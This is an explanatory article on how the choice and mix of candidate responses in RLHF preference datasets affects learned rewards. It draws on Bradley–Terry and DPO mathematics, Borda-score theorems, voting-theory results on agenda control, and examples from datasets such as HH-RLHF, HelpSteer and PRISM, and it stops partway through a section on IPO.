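# How the set of candidate responses shapes measured human preferences in alignment data

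## How preference data are collected and where the candidates come from

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers to the same prompt. Companies and researchers use them to train language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

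Annotators choose among a few candidate responses to each prompt, usually two to four, which together form the candidate set. These are only a small part of what a model could have written. Nearly all candidates come from language models, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide which models to use, how many responses to sample and how to sample them. Those decisions may alter what the data seem to show about human preferences.

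A language model can also replace the human annotator. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, although the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The choice of candidates still matters, because the model also has to compare a particular set of responses.

### One record

In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply is about the strength that faith can bring, while another contains secular comfort and a reminder that healing takes time. An annotator reads both and picks one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and often how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one.

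Most projects then clean the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a further option for "neither is valid". The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still lay more than two points apart. They reasoned that such disagreement meant the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something. If four annotators split evenly over the grief prompt, two at −3 and two at +3, any three of them disagree by six points, so the pair is dropped. If five annotators split three to two, the pair survives, but the minority's judgments are discarded as outliers. The rule makes sense for questions of fact, but where people differ in their values, it can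 remove that difference from the data before training.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the secular reply has a score of 2 and the religious reply has a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks the secular reply. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

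Training does this calculation in reverse, inferring scores from annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators chose the secular reply, a gap of about 1 fits the data best. For each record, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores, then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the secular reply and 1.31 if they chose the religious one. The fitted gap is the same whether all 100 people waver or 73 always want secular comfort and 27 always want the religious kind. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

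In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested how well the formula predicts real choices, using comparisons they had kept out of training. The predicted rates matched the actual rates very well for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, but were slightly too close to 50% for one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. The same reward models did badly on a few comparisons unlike those in their training data. In one, which the researchers had written by hand, the scores strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over an honest "I don't know". The researchers suggest this happened because the training data contained only responses written by models, so raters had never compared anything quite like the human-written answer.

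Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In effect, a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. These scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a peculiarity in the candidate pairs can affect a model trained by either method.

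The formula also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding or removing a third option does not change how the other two compare. In the usual extension to larger sets, each option's share of choices is proportional to exp(score). If a third reply with a score of 1 is added to the two above, the shares become 58% for the secular reply and 21% for each of the others. The secular reply's share falls, but it still gets 2.7 times as many choices as the religious one, as before. Economists and voting theorists apply a related condition to groups. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes Kenneth Arrow's version, in which the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how its members rank A against B. Real annotators may violate the first condition, and a procedure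 for combining their choices may violate the second.

### How some well-known datasets got their candidates

Candidates usually come from temperature sampling, in which the model writes a response word by word, picking each word at random according to its own probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the picks are. Each response is drawn independently, so the second can closely resemble the first. The sampling distribution gives the probability that each possible response enters the candidate set.

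Bai and colleagues used such draws for HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn. Wang, Dong and colleagues took every response in Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) from one model, but in *HelpSteer2* (2024) they always paired responses from different sources. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and steered many of the conversations towards values and controversial topics. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons for Community Alignment from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

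| Dataset | Source of the candidates | Responses per prompt | Independent draws? | Annotator's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Mostly 52-billion-parameter models; same model or two different ones | 2 | Yes, some after filtering | Pick the more helpful (or more harmful) reply |
| HelpSteer | One 43-billion-parameter model | 4 | Yes | Rate each response on its own |
| HelpSteer2 | Three generations of Nvidia models, Mixtral, human writers | 2 | Yes, from two sources | Rate both, one after the other |
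| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 models | 2 | Yes, from two models | Compare on a graded scale |
| PRISM, first turn | 21 models | Up to 4 | Yes | Rate each on a slider, 1 to 100 |
| PRISM, later turns | The participant's top-rated model | 2 | Yes | Rate each on a slider |
| Community Alignment, first turn | Three responses generated together, plus a default Llama response | 4 | No, for the three | Pick one |

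Community Alignment is the exception in the fourth column. Its three joint responses come from negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

Since the early work, annotators have found it hard to compare independent samples from a single model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers trained their reward model on samples from one model and remarked that pairs of similar outputs have no clear right answer. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues also found that two responses from one model were more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and that participants gave them closer scores. The scores may have been closer partly because, by the later turns, each participant was already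 talking to a favourite model.

Using more models helps, but the kind of variety they add matters. HelpSteer2 mixed model sizes and training methods and randomly varied attributes such as verbosity, with the stated aim of making responses more diverse. None of these steps makes a religious reply to the grief prompt more likely. PRISM deliberately removed one kind of variety by telling every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not drive the ratings.

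There is good reason to take candidates from the model being trained, because the reward model will have to score that model's responses and is most accurate on responses similar to its own training data. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair were of high quality, partly because the data contained few such pairs, so they gave crowdworkers newly trained models roughly every week. However, this practice lets earlier choices influence later candidates. Of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, 44,000 used the initial model, 52,000 used responses selected by an early reward model, most often from 16 samples, and 22,000 used models that had already gone through RLHF. In well over half of the helpfulness data, earlier preferences had therefore influenced which responses people could choose from.

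### How one choice among four becomes several pairs

Bradley–Terry training and DPO both use pairs of responses. PRISM and Community Alignment show annotators up to four responses, but their judgments are easy to convert into pairs. If an annotator picks A from A, B, C and D, the choice gives three pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. Zhang and colleagues built their DPO training data this way. These pairs don't show how B, C and D compare with one another. A full ranking of the four does, and gives six pairs. Slider ratings also give up to six, but converting them discards how far apart the ratings were.

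Pairs made this way provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs. Lambert notes that the pairs from one ranking are correlated, and the three pairs above all come from one decision by one person. The conversion also assumes IIA, because it records "A over B" as if the annotator had seen only A and B, when C and D were also on the screen.

### Coverage, weighting and context

The grief prompt shows that candidates can affect measured preferences in separate ways. The simplest is that a kind of response may never appear among them. Coverage is how often a candidate set contains at least one response of a given kind. If a model gives a religious reply in 5% of its draws, a set of four independent draws contains at least one such reply 19% of the time, and a set of two only 10% of the time. At 1% per draw, a set of four contains one 4% of the time. An annotator who wants religious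 comfort and sees four secular replies will choose the best of the four, and the record won't show that they wanted a religious one. Drawing from more models raises coverage only if some of them answer differently, and there is evidence that many models answer alike.

Even when the religious reply does appear, its win rate depends on how often it is compared with each rival. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer it to the secular reply, and 80% prefer it to a curt list of telephone numbers for counselling. If nine in ten of its comparisons are with the secular reply and the rest are with the list, it wins 44% of them overall. If those proportions are reversed, it wins 76%, although the annotators' preferences are the same. A fitted reward model does better than a raw win rate because it adjusts for the strength of each rival. If choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the mix of rivals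 would stop mattering with enough data. When people disagree in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce, the adjustment is only partial and the mix still affects the score.

Context effects change an annotator's preference between the same two responses. An annotator might prefer a secular reply to a gently religious one when those are the only options. If a long sermon is added, the gently religious reply may seem like a sensible compromise and become the favourite. Dataset designers already use a similar effect. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the two HelpSteer2 responses in sequence because their early analysis indicated that this gave better calibrated scores. In the original HelpSteer, annotators rated each response without reference to the others. The newer procedure may well be more careful, but its scores partly reflect the neighbouring response.

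Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Showing only two responses rules out any influence from a third, but it halves the number of chances for an uncommon reply to appear. The problems also need different checks. Researchers can measure coverage by counting the kinds of response in existing candidate sets. They can study weighting by changing how often each pair occurs and refitting the scores. To study context, they need new judgments from people who see the same two responses alongside different alternatives. The available evidence therefore differs too, with voting theory and the mathematics of reward learning mainly about weighting, experiments on human choice about context, and comparisons of surveys with model outputs about coverage. Experiments that train models on different candidate sets also bear on coverage, although replacing the candidates changes the weighting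 too.

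## Voting theory: how choosing the options can decide the outcome

Committees and electorates also choose from a few options that someone else has picked, and political scientists and economists have long studied how much power this gives that person. They use the term "agenda control" for influence over a collective choice that comes from deciding which options people compare, or in what order. Some results depend on a chair who plans ahead or on a series of votes, and preference data often have neither. Other results depend only on adding or leaving out an option.

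### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three replies to the grief prompt: a religious one, a secular one and a practical one that lists counselling services.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Religious | Secular | Practical |
| Ben | Secular | Practical | Religious |
| Carla | Practical | Religious | Secular |

Ana and Carla prefer the religious reply to the secular one. Ana and Ben prefer the secular reply to the practical one. Ben and Carla prefer the practical reply to the religious one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No reply is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote.

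Now suppose a chair holds two votes, first between two of the replies and then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or secular | Religious | Religious or practical | Practical |
| Secular or practical | Secular | Secular or religious | Religious |
| Practical or religious | Practical | Practical or secular | Secular |

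If people vote sincerely, meaning that they always choose whichever of the two options they like better, the chair can get any result by holding back the desired reply until the last vote. Under the order in the top row, Ana gets her last choice. If she saw this coming, she could vote for the secular reply in the first round, and it would then beat the practical one. But if all three annotators look ahead, each order still produces a different winner, so the chair can still get any result by choosing a different order.

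The order would not matter if one of the three were a Condorcet winner, because sincere voters would choose it whenever it came up. The chair's power to change the outcome by setting the order therefore depends on how common cycles are.

### McKelvey's theorem

When the options lie on a single line, such as the size of a budget, and each voter prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, there is no cycle. The median voter's ideal beats every other option. With a second dimension, there is usually no Condorcet winner, because one exists only if the voters' ideals balance around it in a special way, for instance in pairs on opposite sides of it.

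McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that, without that balance, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. He assumed that policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions, each voter prefers points nearer to their own ideal point, people vote sincerely, and there is no Condorcet winner.

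Such a chain can be short. Suppose a committee of three is considering changes to its spending on roads and schools. One member wants no change, another wants 10 million more for roads, and the third wants 10 million more for schools. The table shows one possible series of proposals. The middle columns give the distance between each proposal and each member's ideal, so a lower number is better for that member.

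| Change in roads, schools (millions) | No-change member | Roads member | Schools member | Who votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 (start) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| +6, +6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Roads, schools |
| +6, −5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | No-change, roads |
| +14, +4 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | Roads, schools |
| −13, +4 | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | No-change, schools |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and nobody votes against their own preference. After four votes, the committee has cut spending on roads by 13 million, a result that all three members like less than the original budget. The person who ordered the votes got this result by offering a different majority a small improvement each time and the third member a larger loss.

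*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) showed that the result holds even when preferences aren't measured by distance, as long as they are continuous and no two voters have locally identical ones. It also confirmed that an agenda can lead to outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the table.

The theorem shows that a suitable agenda exists. To use it, the chair must know everyone's preferences, make as many proposals as it takes, and stop the voting at the right moment. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller studied how much control a chair could have in practice. Their analysis used the yolk, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points in half. They found that moving a group towards the centre of its members' ideal points is much easier than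 moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. In the budget example, the chair needs four votes to reach the cut in roads, but a single unanimous vote would restore the original budget.

### A proposal and a fallback

Agenda control can decide the outcome even without a cycle. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a single vote on a single budget. An official, called the setter, proposes an amount. If at least half the voters accept it, it becomes the budget. Otherwise, the budget is a fallback amount that the law has fixed in advance. The setter knows what voters want and prefers the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that more spending would benefit the community.

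Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 5, the fallback is 2, and voters dislike a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The fallback is 3 away from the median voter's ideal, so this voter prefers any budget between 2 and 8 to the fallback, as does everyone with a higher ideal. Together they are a majority, so any proposal in that range passes. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, so 8 passes too, and the setter proposes 8. A budget of 5 would beat both 8 and 2 in a majority vote, but it isn't on the ballot. Voters can't reject 8 in the hope of getting 5, because there won't be another proposal.

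A worse fallback gives the setter more power. The setter can get a budget of 10 when the fallback is 0, but only 6 when it is 4. Once the fallback reaches 5, no larger budget can pass. Romer and Rosenthal also showed that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval, because the tax raises the fallback and weakens the setter's threat. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district that lost its budget vote fell back on an amount calculated from its 1916 spending, plus 6% a year. Those amounts varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs.

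### A flying club

Chairs of real committees know less than the setter in this model, and real voters may not follow such simple rules. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied how an agenda can affect decisions under those conditions. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

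With so many options, a group can vote on sets of them, for instance by first deciding whether to have any large aircraft and only then how many. It isn't obvious how a sincere person should vote at the first stage. Someone who wants one large aircraft but would hate to have five could vote for the set that contains their favourite fleet, against the set that contains the worst one, or for whichever set looks better on average. Plott and Levine therefore modelled each voter as picking among such decision rules with certain probabilities, which lets the designer of an agenda predict how the group will probably vote.

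Plott and Levine then ran experiments on this kind of voting and concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an accident. They claimed only that, within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone, and they did not yet know where that range ends. Still, their agenda worked on people whose individual votes they could not predict, a case McKelvey's theorem doesn't cover.

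### Issues that never come up

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) describes a kind of power that, unlike a chair's design of an agenda, leaves no record for others to examine. Bachrach and Baratz were answering political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power in New Haven by recording who proposed, supported and blocked particular decisions. They argued that this method misses people who exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public debate, because an issue that is kept out completely never leads to a decision that researchers can study.

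One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples is a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl concluded that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. The record of votes would look the same in both cases. They added that people who dominate in this way may not be aware of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

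The problem with this argument is that almost any silence could be a sign of hidden power. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the record, such as what residents say they want when asked directly.

### Adding and deleting candidates

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1992) studies a chair who knows every voter's preferences and wants a particular candidate to win. The chair can't change anyone's mind, but can add or delete candidates or voters, or split the election into stages.

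Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters to compare voting rules, but it also shows how much power choosing the candidates can give.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If only A and C stand, C wins by 15 votes to 8. If B joins them and the candidate with the most first choices wins, B gets 9 votes, A gets 8 and C comes last with 6. The chair can also make any of the three win by removing one of the others. A beats B by 12 to 11 if C is removed, B beats C by 13 to 10 if A is removed, and C beats A if B is removed.

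Some voting rules resist some kinds of control. If only a Condorcet winner can win, adding candidates never helps a candidate who wasn't already winning, because it only adds rivals to beat. Deleting candidates can still help, by removing rivals the candidate couldn't beat. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that working out which candidates to add or delete is computationally hard in general, with no known method that is fast for every large election. *Elections with Few Voters* reports much more varied results for small electorates, where control can be easy. Computational difficulty also protects only against a chair who is seeking a particular result, and a change in the candidates can alter the winner even if nobody planned it.

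### What omission does to preference data

Whoever samples responses for a preference dataset decides which pairs people vote on and which options never appear, much like a committee chair who controls the agenda. The effect of leaving options out carries over most easily from voting theory to preference data. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a budget of 5 loses because it isn't on the ballot, although a majority prefers it to both options that are. Similarly, a religious reply that never enters the candidate set can't be chosen, however many annotators would have preferred it and even if nobody meant to exclude it. HelpSteer3-Preference lets annotators mark that "neither is valid", but this doesn't record which reply they wanted.

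Omission is harder to define for responses than for budgets. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the options could be the few responses on the screen, all possible responses, or even probability distributions over responses. If the options are all possible responses, every dataset leaves out almost all of them, but most omissions are harmless because the missing responses are gibberish or close variants of others. The analogy is useful when a whole kind of response is missing and a substantial number of people would have chosen it.

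A reward model can score any response, including kinds that no annotator has compared, whereas a committee can only adopt a proposal that somebody makes. Halpern and colleagues note that the model has to generalise from evaluated responses to unseen ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. If annotators often chose religious replies to other prompts, the reward model might score one highly here as well. Leaving a reply out of a single candidate set therefore does less damage than leaving an option off a ballot. This generalisation helps less when that kind of reply is rare throughout the data, because the score is then a guess. Anthropic's early reward models, for example, scored the honest reply "I don't know" inaccurately.

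### Sampling without a plan

McKelvey's chair and Romer and Rosenthal's setter both look for the agenda that serves them best. When a language model produces candidates by temperature sampling, no one is choosing them to steer annotators towards a particular outcome, such as the worst reply they would still accept, so the most extreme results from this work don't carry over. If the sampler's choices were unrelated to what people value, many of their effects would cancel out over thousands of prompts.

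A model's tendencies don't cancel out in this way. If it gives secular replies to almost every prompt about grief, religious replies will be missing from almost every comparison, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this. Bachrach and Baratz's account fits this case better than McKelvey's, because it doesn't require anyone to be aware of their influence. It also explains why, when a dataset has no religious winners, preference data alone can't show whether annotators didn't want religious replies or never saw any.

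Anthropic's researchers deliberately chose what annotators would see when they used an early reward model to pick candidates. They wanted better responses, and nothing suggests that they wanted to favour one set of values. But the superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's example also means well, and the superintendent's choice of proposal still leaves voters with a budget of 8.

### Why the order matters less than the choice of pairs

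In a committee, the chair can influence the outcome by ordering the votes, because each vote eliminates an option. Reward learning doesn't eliminate options, and the total penalty is the same whatever order the comparisons come in. If Ana, Ben and Carla each compare all three pairs of replies, each reply wins one majority contest by two to one and loses the other by the same margin. This cycle gives the three replies equal best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores.

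However, leaving out one of the pairs has much the same effect as choosing the order. Suppose nobody compares the practical reply with the religious one. The religious reply beats the secular one by two to one, a score gap of 0.69, and the secular reply beats the practical one by the same margin. The religious reply therefore scores 1.39 above the practical one, and the formula predicts that 80% of people prefer it, although only Ana does. If a different pair is missing, a different reply ranks first.

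If responses are sampled independently from one model, annotators will probably compare any two kinds of reply that are both common. Pairing only responses from different sources, as in HelpSteer2, can make it more likely that some of these comparisons are missing. If practical and religious replies came mainly from one source and secular replies from another, annotators would rarely compare practical replies with religious ones. Comparisons on similar prompts might fill the gap, but only if they include that kind of pair.

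Conversations can reintroduce a weak form of elimination. In PRISM, only the participant's favourite model continued after the first turn. This is less dangerous than a committee's series of votes, because one person's consistent ranking contains no cycles. But when developers repeat training and sample new candidates from the resulting model, many people's choices can help determine which options come next.

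### An extra candidate can change the scores of the others

Combining all the comparisons doesn't remove the effect of adding a candidate. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, the probability that a random annotator prefers a given response to another drawn from the sampling distribution. If A, B and C are three responses and the 23 voters are annotators who see every pair equally often, C gets the highest score because it wins 54% of its comparisons, while B wins 52% and A wins 43%.

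If the model never produces A, only the comparison between B and C remains, and B wins it by 13 to 10. A had the lowest score of the three, but including it put C ahead of B, because C beats A easily while B narrowly loses to A. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. The result on adding and deleting candidates therefore also applies to a method that has no rounds of voting and no chair, at least in the idealised case.

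Because the comparisons in this example form a cycle, the winner also depends on how they are combined. Conitzer and colleagues applied three well-known voting rules to these rankings, with all three candidates standing, and each rule produced a different winner. Using the Bradley–Terry model amounts to choosing a voting rule.

### Strategic feedback

Agenda theorists worry about strategic voting because it changes which agendas work. Ana could keep her last choice from winning by voting for the secular reply in the first round. Annotators rarely have a reason to vote strategically, because they usually judge one candidate set at a time, don't know how others will vote, and have little to gain from a particular score.

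Strategic feedback would look different. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the score the evaluator wanted. Using the median would prevent this, because it stays at 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues warn developers not to rely on evaluators' ignorance of how a system uses their ratings. The risk would grow if organised groups knew that their ratings would shape a widely used model. But exaggeration works only on responses that evaluators can see. An annotator who gives every secular reply the lowest rating still can't use those ratings to request a religious one.

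## Mathematical results: how the mix of candidates changes the learned reward

In the example with 23 voters, adding response A moved C ahead of B because Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. The short proof of this theorem separates the effect of people's preferences on the result from the effect of the choice of candidates.

### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Take a single prompt. Let D(z) be the probability that a draw from the sampling distribution is response z, and let P(y, z) be the probability that a random annotator prefers y to z, with P(y, y) set to ½. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a random candidate, where the sum covers every possible response z:

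B(y) = Σ D(z) × P(y, z)

The theorem applies to an idealised case in which the number of comparisons is unlimited, the two responses in each pair are independent draws from D, and the reward model can give any response any score without changing the other responses' scores.

Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the fitted scores predict a win rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) for y against z. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would reduce the average penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, raising r(y) slightly helps if y wins more often than the scores predict, and hurts if y wins less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates against a random candidate are therefore equal for every response:

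Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y)

For fixed fitted scores r(z), the function f(t) = Σ D(z) × σ(t − r(z)) increases with t because every term does. The equation above gives f(r(y)) = B(y) for every y. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, which completes the proof.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the theorem for RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the scores implied by DPO have the same ordering.

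Real reward models are less flexible than the theorem assumes, because the same parameters produce every score and have to fit all the comparisons at once. Fitting a common kind of comparison can make the model get a rare kind wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a simple reward model ranks two responses the wrong way round even though every annotator agrees about them. The mix of candidates can therefore affect the scores in a second way, which the Borda formula leaves out.

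### Direct contests and third responses

Subtracting one Borda score from another shows what the mix does. For any two responses x and y:

B(x) − B(y) = [D(x) + D(y)] × [P(x, y) − ½] + Σ D(z) × [P(x, z) − P(y, z)]

The sum covers every response other than x and y. The first part compares x and y directly. The second part measures how much better x does than y against each of the other responses, weighted by how common that response is.

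Collecting more comparisons improves the estimates of the win rates P but does not change the probabilities D, which the dataset's designers set when they choose the models and the sampling method. If the two parts of the formula have opposite signs, as they do for B and C in the 23-voter example, D determines which part is larger, even with unlimited data. Near-duplicates also matter because several versions of one answer together make up a larger share of D.

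### Two types of annotator and three responses

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the ranking depends on a very small change in the mix. Two types of annotator are equally common, and each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

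Type A puts response 1 ahead of response 2 by 5 points, so a type A annotator picks response 1 in 99.3% of comparisons between them. Type B puts it behind by 6 points and picks it in 0.2%. Averaging the two types gives 49.8%. The same calculation for the other pairs completes the table:

| Preference | Type A | Type B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 1 over 3 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
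| 2 over 3 | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

Response 2 is the Condorcet winner, though it beats response 1 by a tiny margin. It also has the highest average reward. However, response 1 does 5.5 percentage points better than response 2 against response 3. If d is the share of response 3 among the candidates, the difference formula becomes:

B(1) − B(2) = −0.0021 × (1 − d) + 0.0545 × d

This is negative when d is below about 0.037 and positive when it is above. How the remaining probability is split between responses 1 and 2 makes no difference. With equal shares of those two, the Borda scores are:

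| Share of response 3 | Borda score of 1 | Borda score of 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.05% | 50.14% | Response 2 |
| 0.04 | 50.20% | 50.18% | Response 1 |
| One third | 52.4% | 50.7% | Response 1 |

Raising the share of response 3 from 0.02 to 0.04 therefore reverses DPO's ranking of the other two responses, although response 3 is nobody's favourite and no one's preferences have changed.

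Near the switch, the two scores are almost tied, so the reversal alone would hardly affect the trained model. Suppose the constant in DPO's score is 0.1. Compared with the starting model, training with a share of 0.02 lowers the odds of response 1 against response 2 by about 4%, while training with a share of 0.04 raises them by less than 1%. A larger change in the mix has a larger practical effect. If all three responses are equally common, training roughly doubles the odds.

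The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. Shirali and colleagues show that, with equal shares, halving every reward gap before applying the formula ranks response 2 first again. The order of the average rewards does not change.

### A test on survey questions

Shirali and colleagues tested how often a different mix could change the ranking of real options, using 1,519 questions with at least three possible answers from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and inferred each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then calculated Borda scores with all answers equally common, and searched for the smallest change in the mix that would swap the ranking of any two answers.

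A different mix of candidate answers could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. The size of a change in the mix is its total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move from some answers to others. A distance under 0.23 was enough in half the cases, which probably means half of those 306 questions. With four answers at 25% each, that could mean raising one to 48% and lowering the others to about 17%.

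One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal shares, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. Changing the mix by a distance of 0.2 was enough to put a different answer at the top of the Borda ranking.

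Several features of the test make the 20% figure hard to interpret. The search was for the most effective change, and most changes of the same size would have less effect. The test also counted a swap even if the two scores ended up almost equal. The method treats everyone with the same political leaning as having the same rewards, so it can miss disagreement within a party. For most questions, the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward, perhaps because the groups gave similar answers.

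On the other hand, the mix of responses from a language model may be much further from equal than the mixes in this test. If one of four kinds of reply makes up 90% of a model's output, the mix's distance from equal shares is 0.65. The survey test makes it plausible that the mix matters for a substantial minority of questions on which people disagree, but the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to chatbot responses.

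### When the mix doesn't matter

If the whole population's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a single set of scores s satisfies P(y, z) = σ(s(y) − s(z)) for every pair. These scores make the two sides of the best-fit equation equal term by term, whatever the values of D. With enough data, training therefore recovers the same score differences from any mix that includes all the responses.

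Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the group's combined win rates may not. Under Bradley–Terry, multiplying the win rates of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 gives the same number as multiplying the win rates of 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 1 over 3. In the example with two types, the products are 0.110 and 0.138, so no three scores can reproduce all the win rates. Training therefore fits some win rates less accurately than others, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often.

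Under a weaker condition, the mix of candidates can change the size of the gaps but not the ranking. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study preferences that are strongly transitive. This means that if x at least ties with y, and y at least ties with z, then x's win rate against z is at least as high as both x's win rate against y and y's win rate against z. It follows that if x beats y, x also does at least as well as y against every third response. Both parts of the difference formula then favour x, so no mix can reverse the ranking. The example with two types fails this condition because response 2 beats response 1 but does worse than response 1 against response 3.

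It is hard to say how often real preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues built tables of win rates from the HelpSteer ratings, using four responses per prompt. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 that contained cycles. But they calculated the win rates from ratings with a formula instead of asking many people to compare the same responses, so the tables provide little evidence about disagreement between people.

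A ranking that never changes with the mix may still poorly reflect what people want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer a medium one. The medium summary has the lowest average reward (1, compared with 1.33 for the others), yet it narrowly beats each of them in direct comparisons and has the highest Borda score under every mix. Halpern and colleagues note a classic criticism of Borda's rule, that it can favour bland options over ones that some people love and others dislike.

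### Identity preference optimization

Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, like DPO, but does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. It looks for a model whose responses beat a random candidate as often as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution has a simple closed form:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(k × B(y))

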